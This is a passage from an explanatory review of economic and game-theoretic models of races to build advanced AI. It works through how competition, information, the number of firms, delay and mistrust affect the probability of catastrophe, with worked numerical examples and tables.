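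The figure of 6 depends on the chosen values of µ and e. At those values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information, so the two effects almost exactly balance in a race without luck. Other values would move the crossing point or remove it.

It is also hard to say how decisive a race to AGI would be. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), suggests that decisiveness is low if researchers do not know which methods will work, and high if they only need to run known methods on more computing power. If this is right, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and become dangerous as AGI got closer.

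### Evidence from military races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from military history. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed Americans that they were slightly behind. The American government then prioritized its own delayed project and had a satellite in orbit within four months. This fits the prediction that public knowledge of a narrow gap speeds up a race.

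Their example of a wide gap is less convincing. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force wrongly believed that it was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief drove a dangerous American build-up, which credible disclosure might have prevented. But the Americans kept building after they learned that the gap was wide and in their favour. By 1961 they knew that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had built more than 1,000.

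The atomic bomb is a better test because the precautions concerned a possible disaster. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. The model predicts this if decisiveness rose, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which alone would explain much of the haste and secrecy.

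### Choosing what to reveal

All these models take what teams know as given, whereas real developers influence what their rivals know by choosing what to publish. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research.

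The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a warning prompts a rival to speed up, so they publish dangerous findings less often. In Ding's illustrative numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly, because the defenders' work outweighs the extra haste. With a larger reward for reporting, more laboratories publish, but the rival then speeds up after every warning and the warnings do more harm than good.

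A confidential channel to the defenders works much better in the same example. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

Ding's main real example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that at least one competitor saw it as an advertisement. Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The announcement also included benchmark results, so a rival did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone. Secrecy also has a drawback in a race that unfolds over time because, as Gan notes, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

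### When disaster is much worse than losing

An enmity of 1 seems extreme if the disaster could be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence, and allows a catastrophe to be far worse than victory is good. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but the older model already allows for it. Changing the scale so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1 gives

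e = W/(1 + C).

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), enmity is 0.1. Fear of catastrophe therefore lowers enmity, just as friendship between the teams would.

Such fear reduces the risk a great deal, but not always enough. With e = 0.1, µ = 1 and two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk without information and a 10% risk with public information, but a 39% risk with private information. In the private case, strong teams use nearly all of their advantage for safety, so every team ends up with a similar score. A team can then overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, so it is still tempted to make one even though it hardly minds losing.

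Roussel and colleagues change the choice each state faces. A state can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which leads to catastrophe 15% of the time if it wins. Their formulas imply that two equally capable states, with W = 1 and a decisiveness of 10, both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if C is above about 8.9. Between these values, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

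A gap in capability can lead the two states to choose differently. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and C is 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because racing is its only real chance of winning. The laggard wins 38% of the time, so the probability of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that laggards can be more cautious. If hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits until it has caught up with the leader before deploying a risky technology.

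Governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues point to surveys, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government's estimate of C is high enough to make that government pause.

### When every system is in play

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team succeeds. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every team develops its own version of the technology and these versions then compete. Each team decides how tightly to restrict its system. A less restricted system is stronger in the later contest, but if any system passes an unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe.

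The risk depends only on the system with the loosest restrictions, so one team's caution achieves nothing unless the others share it. A more cautious team can relax its restrictions to match the loosest without adding danger, and doing so improves its odds of winning. Every team therefore ends up with the same restrictions as the most reckless one, even if some care much more about winning than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect, in which a state that is less concerned about disasters takes fewer precautions and its more careful rival responds by dropping some of its own.

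Polborn gives each team a payoff of −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning. The contest follows Tullock's formula with an exponent α. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest equilibrium risk with N teams is

1/(1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N − 1)απ)).

When π = 0.1, meaning a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, two teams still run a 6.7% risk of catastrophe at α = 3 and a 42% risk at α = 30. A team on its own would run no risk, because it would win anyway. If the contest is decisive enough, all the teams drop their restrictions completely, however small the prize.

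Adding more teams makes the race safer. At α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 4.5% with five teams. This is slightly too low, because the formula ensures only that no team gains from a small change. At 4.5%, one team could gain by making its system about 50% looser. The lowest risk at which no team would gain from any change is about 4.7%. Even with this correction, adding teams lowers the risk in this example, as Polborn found, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually found the opposite.

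The two models' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about losing teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so a team in a crowded race can skimp with little risk to itself. In Polborn's, a careless loser can still destroy everyone, so skimping is just as dangerous to a team in a crowded race. The benefit of skimping also shrinks as rivals are added, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

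Polborn's result also depends on all the systems sharing one threshold, so that five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. That assumption would be reasonable if a law of nature determined the danger, as it does for whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, but it is less reasonable for AI systems that different companies train in different ways. If each system posed an independent risk, the same choices would produce a total risk of about 13% with two teams and more than 20% with five. The number of teams may also affect how they use scarce resources, which *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes in a later model.

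### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. With two teams, no information, µ = 1, e = 1 and no luck, weighting both teams equally cuts each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Each team takes fewer precautions because they bring it only half the benefit if it wins. Counting only the winner's safety therefore understates the risk of a bitter race if losers can also cause harm.

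The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by exactly one unit. If full precautions slowed a team down by only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the risk in the example with two teams and no information would fall from 50% to zero. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much precautions actually slow a developer down, which neither paper estimates from data.

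Some precautions probably also slow a team down more than others. Some tests are quick and catch serious faults, while near-perfect safety might take years. Emery and colleagues mention earlier work in which actors chose more safety when safety and speed traded off in this way. Even a hurried team might then keep the quickest precautions and drop only the slow ones. That is reassuring if the quick ones prevent the worst disasters, but nobody knows whether they do.

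Speed may damage safety in another way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If new systems arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for this work. A developer could devote the same share of its effort to safety as before and still know less about safety when it built AGI.

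Finally, the models assume that teams know how risky their choices are, and the results are very sensitive to this assumption. In the same example, if both teams believed the danger was half as large as it really was, they would take no precautions and disaster would be certain. If they believed it was twice as large, they would take full precautions and there would be no risk.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to make such an estimate. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, reportedly said that he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers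 had wrongly assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would hardly react.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that all the teams assess the danger the same way, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose each developer has a one-in-five chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is 36% with two developers and 67% with five, even if none of them cares who wins.

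## Models in which firms divide resources between speed and safety

In Polborn's 2025 model, the only downside of precautions is that they weaken a team in the later competition. For real developers, precautions also take up engineers and chips that could have been used to build a more capable system. Polborn briefly considers a version in which pushing the technology further is costly. Players who care much less about winning may then hold back instead of matching the most reckless player, and high enough costs can keep everyone from dropping all restrictions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, focus on scarce resources in their 2026 model.

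### Splitting a fixed pool among more firms

Each firm in this model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and split them among more firms. The firms then spend more of the total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

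A firm that owned the whole pool would have no rival, so it would hurry only to enjoy the benefits of AGI sooner, and it would weigh those benefits against the danger. If two firms share the pool, each can also use speed to take a win from the other, which helps that firm but gives the two no benefit overall. With ten firms, each would otherwise lose nine-tenths of the wins to the others, so it has even more to gain by outrunning them.

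A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose N firms share a pool equally, and each spends a fraction z of its resources on speed. If a firm wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability z. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. If they all spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of T per year, so T = 1 means an average wait of one year. In equilibrium,

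0.05(1 − 4z) + Tz[(1 − 1/N)(1 − z) − 2z] = 0.

The first term comes from the timing of AGI, and is positive when the firms want AGI sooner and negative when they want it later. The term with 1 − 1/N is the reward for beating rivals, which is zero for a single firm and grows with the number of firms. The 2z is what a firm loses by making its own AGI more dangerous.

The table gives the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe for a small pool (T = 0.1) and a pool ten times as large (T = 1).

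| Firms | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 26% | 28% |
| 10 | 27% | 30% |

In both columns, the risk rises as more firms share the same pool. Most of the increase comes from the first few firms, because adding a second firm creates a rivalry, while going from five to ten only intensifies it.

Adding rivals had the opposite effect in Polborn's 2025 model, where a careless firm could destroy everyone even if it lost the race. In the example here, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins.

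### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they keep racing even though AGI has negative expected value for them.

Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, that a firm may as well join the race and hope to win, because a catastrophe would hit it either way.

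The critical number in the example is three. With five firms and the large pool, each firm has a 14% chance of winning safely and a 28% chance of suffering a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 0.13 when AGI arrives. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit would give up its 14% chance of a safe win and still suffer any catastrophe that the other four caused. Quitting would delay AGI somewhat, but even allowing for that, the firm's expected loss would double.

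This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AGI while building it. But they might also do so because they think the danger is serious but worth accepting, or that their own company would be more careful than its rivals.

The critical number depends on how bad a catastrophe is for a firm compared with how good it is to win. If a catastrophe in the example were half as bad for a firm, the critical number would be four. If it were nine times as bad, any race with more than two firms would be above the critical number. The number of companies in the industry is therefore not enough to tell whether they would prefer that nobody built AGI.

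### Why extra resources can raise or lower the risk

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because developers can do more safety work alongside their work on capability, as UChicago Harris reports. When there are more firms than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

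The same thing happens in the example. Multiplying every firm's resources by ten lowers the risk from 24% to 21% with two firms, makes no difference with three, and raises it from 26% to 28% with five.

This happens in the example because firms with more resources reach AGI sooner however they divide them, so a given change in the division moves the date by less. Two firms expect to gain from AGI, so impatience pushes them to hurry. When they have more resources, they gain less from hurrying and can spend a larger share on safety. Five firms expect to lose from AGI, so they hold back to delay it. When they have more resources, slowing down delays AGI by less, so they have less reason to hold back and put a larger share into speed.

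A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one, although it would delay AGI in both.

### What a month of delay is worth

Companies in Gan's model also divide a scarce resource, computing power, among research on more capable AI, safety research and services to customers, but Gan uses the model to estimate how much of their haste comes from the contest. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

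Gan keeps safety research at 5% of computing power, so a company that slows down uses the spare chips to serve customers, not to do more safety research. Delay can still reduce the danger, because safety researchers keep learning. Gan fixes the safety share because the companies' payoff does not include income from customers. If companies could choose the share, they would move all the chips that serve customers into safety research, which no real company would do. The model therefore shows how fast companies go, but not how they would divide their resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study that division.

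The danger comes from using a powerful system, which creates some risk every month, and from training a more powerful one, which creates risk with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Slowing down means that a company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also that it spends more months at each level. To compare the two effects, Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole takeoff period. If the total, called the cumulative hazard, is H, the probability of a catastrophe is

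P = 1 − e^(−H).

A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At the companies' racing speed in the baseline, V is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. The extra safety knowledge lowers the hazard by about 0.108, and the extra month of exposure raises it by about 0.026. If the whole industry took one month longer, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

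An extra month of delay is worth less when companies are already going slowly, at least in the baseline, and its value could even be negative. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, it would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and neither a racing company nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down in this model.

A fast takeoff also weakens the case for delay. If the takeoff period lasted nine months at full speed and carried the same total danger, each month of exposure would carry a risk of 6.4% instead of 2.6%. Beyond a certain speed, going faster would make another month of delay less valuable, because the companies would be moving through a more dangerous period.

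### The hurdle a month must clear

A company accepts a month of delay only if the month is worth more than it costs. Gan calls this cost the hurdle.

Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. All the companies then arrive together, so delay does not change any company's odds of winning. Its only drawback is that they receive their rewards later. Gan discounts the future at 3% a year, so the hurdle is r = 0.25% a month.

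A company that decides alone sees less benefit from delay because of the hazard externality. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of V.

The company also loses more, because it falls behind its rivals. Gan's parameter for the advantage of arriving early, κ, is 0.075, so each month of head start improves a company's odds against each rival by about 8%. If three companies are otherwise level, a one-month head start raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points.

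Let B be the value of a company that survives without winning. Gan sets the prize at 3B. Each company expects to win a third of the time, so its expected stake is B + 3B/3 = 2B. A 1.7 percentage point increase in the chance of winning 3B is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of that stake. Discounting adds 0.25%, so the company gains 2.75% by arriving a month earlier.

It speeds up until a third of V equals 2.75%, which happens when V is about 8.3%. With N companies, the condition is

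V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which is one half in the baseline.

The 8.3% has three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25%. The hazard externality adds 0.50%, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard it causes behaves as if it were three times as impatient. The contest adds the remaining 7.5%. A racing company therefore refuses any month of delay that would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by less than 8.3%, while under a common rule a month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that hazard by more than 0.25%.

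### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, regardless of who arrives first. To remove the hazard externality, Gan makes each company count all the hazard from its own research. The table shows the results for three companies. The time in the second row is calculated from Gan's formula.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
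|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probability of a catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

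The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest gives a company a large private gain from speed, and the hazard externality triples the weight of that gain because the company ignores two-thirds of the harm. Without the contest, the tripling applies only to the 0.25% from discounting. If the hazard externality is removed instead, the company still gains 2.75% from arriving a month earlier, but it weighs this against all the hazard its research causes. Quoting the 91% alone as the contest's share of the danger would therefore be misleading.

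The common rule in the table is extreme because it cuts the share of computing power used for research to less than a thousandth. AI still passes the last milestone within six years because computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the companies do, but investors might stop paying for new data centres if AI improved so slowly. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the probability of a catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

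This rule also serves only the companies, because it leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe. The best pace for society as a whole could be faster or slower, depending on the size of these effects.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan takes it, the 18-month takeoff period and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, strict regulation is assumed to reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how fast safety researchers learn. Gan describes all these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

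Gan also assumes the speed of research, half of all computing power, and fits the strength of the contest to it. At that speed, a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation shows that discounting and the externality are too weak to explain such fast research if the danger is 75%, but it does not show that the contest makes real companies hurry.

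A simpler explanation is that companies think the danger is much lower. The value of a month at a given speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so it falls to 0.63% if the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 10%. This is below the 0.75% hurdle companies would have without a contest. Companies that believed this probability would spend at least half of their computing power on research even if the first to arrive gained nothing. Gan finds that, below a probability of about 11.8%, no contest, however weak or strong, can make a 50% share the equilibrium, because companies would want to go faster than that even without one.

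Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should make a catastrophe more likely. As a cautious alternative, Gan also fits the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe. The value of a month at racing speed is then 1.7%, and a common rule would reduce the danger to about 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause on average.

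Gan's model also makes an assumption that works in the opposite direction, which is that a company can lose no more than it has at stake. A company that loses everything gets the same payoff as if nobody ever built the AI, so the model has no critical number above which companies would prefer that nobody succeeded. Executives who fear for their own lives have more to lose. If a catastrophe were twice as bad for them as losing their stake in the industry, a month of delay would be worth about twice as much to them. The contest would then have to be even stronger to explain why they use half of their computing power for research.

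The results also depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If κ is half as large, racing companies use only 8% of their computing power for research, the takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the probability of a catastrophe is 49%. If κ is twice as large, they use all the computing power not devoted to safety for research, and the probability is 81%. Better evidence about how often an early lead turns into lasting market power would therefore narrow the range considerably.

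Companies respond to progress in safety by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. Suppose safety researchers learned 25% faster. If the companies kept the same speed, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But a month of delay would now be worth less to them, so they would raise the research share from 50% to 61%. The probability would then fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

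### What another company adds

With two companies in Gan's baseline, the research share is 11% and the probability of a catastrophe is 53%. With four or five companies, the research share reaches its limit of 95%, and the probability is 81%.

These figures depend on Gan's assumption that, at a given speed, the industry is equally dangerous however many companies it contains. Gan assumes this to isolate the companies' incentives. When the number of companies rises from three to five, each company's share of the hazard falls from a third to a fifth, so each has less reason to care about the hazard it causes.

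Gan also considers the case in which every company adds its own hazard. This may be more realistic, since a fourth company training powerful systems does not make the other three less dangerous. A company's concern about its own hazard then stays the same as rivals enter, and only the contest changes. The table compares the hurdles that follow from Gan's two formulas.

| Companies | Total hazard fixed at a given speed | Each company adds its own hazard |
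|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

If each company adds its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at three companies and then falls. In a crowded race, a company is unlikely to win, and a month's lead raises its chance by less, about 1.2 percentage points with five companies compared with 1.7 with three. More of its expected wealth also comes from what it would keep if it didn't win. Each company therefore goes somewhat more slowly in a race of five than in a race of three.

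In Gan's calculations, the total danger still rises when five companies race instead of three, because each company's extra caution is too small to offset the risk from two more companies. Three companies that each spend 25% of their computing power on research produce a 66% risk of catastrophe. Five companies at the same speed would produce a risk of about 83%, because more systems could go wrong. Five racing companies would each spend more than 25%, so their risk would be above about 83%, compared with 75% for three racing companies.

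Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that more competitors mean more danger, but they disagree about whether each competitor behaves worse. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about a new competitor's resources. In their result on fragmentation, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources, so more firms means smaller firms. In Gan's model, new companies bring their own data centres, and their rivals keep all of theirs.

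If a shortage of advanced chips limits the whole industry, a new company mostly takes chips that others would have used, and a fixed pool is the better description. If the new company attracts new investors and chipmakers expand to serve it, Gan's assumption is closer. The difference also matters for mergers and closures. Two companies that merge and keep all their chips would reduce the number of rivals without reducing the industry's resources, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' comparison. A company that closes and leaves its chips unused would remove a rival and a source of hazard, as in Gan's model. In the version of that model where each company adds its own hazard, a closure that reduced four companies to three would make the survivors race slightly harder but lower the total danger.

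## Models in which teams choose when to advance and when to wait

The companies in Gan's model choose one level of research effort and keep to it for the whole takeoff period, and most of the earlier models also let each team decide only once. Real developers can watch their rivals, hold back a finished system, and change speed when a rival does. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered "I think so". A team that decides only once cannot make a conditional offer like this or punish a rival that breaks the agreement.

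### How fear of being beaten removes the value of waiting

A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option. If the future is uncertain, waiting usually has value, because the firm may learn that the investment would have been a mistake. Tan applies this idea to the release of an AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Two teams can each release an AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and the first team gains its value, V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each team D. Safety research raises p as time passes. If the second team gains nothing from a safe AGI, the expected payoffs are

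first team: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second team: −(1 − p)D.

Suppose V = 30, I = 10, D = 100 and p = 0.8. Releasing the AGI now has an expected payoff of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, so a team without a rival would wait. If further research raised p to 0.9, the payoff would rise to 27 − 10 − 10 = 7.

Now suppose the team is sure that its rival will release an AGI immediately if the team does not. Waiting then gives the team no more research time, and it expects to lose 20 from the catastrophe the rival's AGI might cause. The team would rather release its own AGI first, with an expected loss of 6. Acting early to stop a rival from acting first is called pre-emption.

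The term (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when the team compares them. Moving first is better whenever pV exceeds I, which in the example means whenever V is above 12.5. A team that counted the catastrophe as a loss caused by release would break even only at a V of 37.5. If D were 1,000, that value would rise to 262.5, but the teams would still race whenever V was above 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster, which many people expect to serve as a warning, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

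This result depends on the team being certain that its rival will release its AGI. If neither team releases, both get 0, which is better than −6. Let q be the probability that the rival releases if the team waits. A team that waits then loses 20q on average, so it should wait if q is below 0.3. If D is 1,000, a team that releases loses 186 on average and a team that waits loses 200q, so the team should wait unless it is at least 93% sure that the rival will release. A larger catastrophe therefore restrains a team that has some doubt about its rival, and the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only when q is 1.

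Tan accepts a version of this point. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes teams before a race, and that once a race is under way, each team should expect the other to go ahead. Tan draws a similar contrast with the Cold War, when a country that did not attack could expect to survive because its enemy feared retaliation. But two AGI developers that both wait also survive. The cases differ in how confident each side can be that the other will wait, which Tan assumes instead of deriving. The calculation also compares payoffs at a single moment. Tan leaves the best time for release to later work, so the model does not show how the expectation of a rival's release arises.

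Greater danger can even speed up the race if each team thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a team believes its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.75. Moving first then appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 5 to the team when D is 100. The lowest AGI value at which it races falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 200, the team will release an AGI that is worth nothing, just to stop its rival from going first. Both teams can believe they are the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

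Extra liability for the first mover has the opposite effect. If that team alone must pay a further sum when its AGI proves unsafe, the sum appears in only one of the two payoffs, so it does not cancel. In the original example, a liability of 100 raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5. At 62.5, the two teams together break even on release, since their combined loss in a catastrophe would be 200.

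### Two firms that can match each other's pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that the firms do not control. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause after passing that level, the existing system stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

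Each firm's profit rises as its own capability grows and falls as its rival's grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and that the firms discount the future at 15% a year.

If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by only 5% a year but there is no danger. Racing together is better for both firms if the chance of disaster is below 5% a year. No threat can then keep them pacing forever, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms are also impatient enough and start level with safety, they will race forever in every equilibrium.

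When the danger exceeds 5% a year, both firms would prefer to pace, but each firm's choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. If the leading firm slows down on its own, the growth from its own progress falls from 20% to 10% a year. If its rival will race regardless, slowing down is worthwhile only when the danger exceeds 10% a year. Between 5% and 10%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The firms pace if each expects the other to, and they can sustain this by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing.

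Above 10%, a leader gains from slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. When the firms are level, one firm's slowdown does not by itself reduce the danger, because the other keeps advancing. But it puts the other firm in the lead, which gives that firm a reason to slow down too, and this protects them both. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in every equilibrium, given further conditions on how fast safety advances and how impatient the firms are.

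Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, because firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. In Gan's model, companies respond to faster safety research by speeding up. However, they face some danger at every level of capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid danger by staying below a threshold.

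This line is a convenient assumption, and the firms may not be able to see where it is. They also have to start pacing early enough. When two firms are level and already above the line, and the danger is 8% a year, the formulas imply that they will pause rather than race only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years.

### Hidden progress and mistrust

The threat to race works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a system and releasing it. During the delay, the system is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

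Suppose a firm secretly races at full speed while its rival keeps to half speed. If the rival takes two years to find out, the cheater gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but only at the same speed, so the lead is permanent. Slower detection allows a larger lead and so increases the temptation to cheat.

The table applies their formulas to the same invented example. Values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

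| Danger per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | 8.2 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | No limit |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because the firms then have little to gain from cooperating. A greater danger makes them willing to tolerate more secrecy. The exact delays depend on the invented growth rates. The assumption that unreleased systems are harmless probably makes secrecy look safer than it is, since a developer could also lose control of a system it uses only internally.

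*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Here the danger comes only from advancing, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a greater danger shortens the race. If firms learn this only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race until a disaster occurs. In one numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 years. Doubling the danger raises that threshold to 35 years.

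Mistrust is harder to overcome. Each firm may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium if each believes there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. This threshold is low, but the example is also extremely dangerous, since disaster is expected after about one year of racing.

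Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help firms that distrust each other. When each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%, two willing firms can both stop at the outset if the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they cannot, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again, since a willing rival will soon follow.

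### Safe and unsafe strategies that spread by imitation

The firms in these models calculate the consequences of every choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy what has worked for others. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs. After comparing results, a developer is more likely to adopt another's strategy if that strategy earned more.

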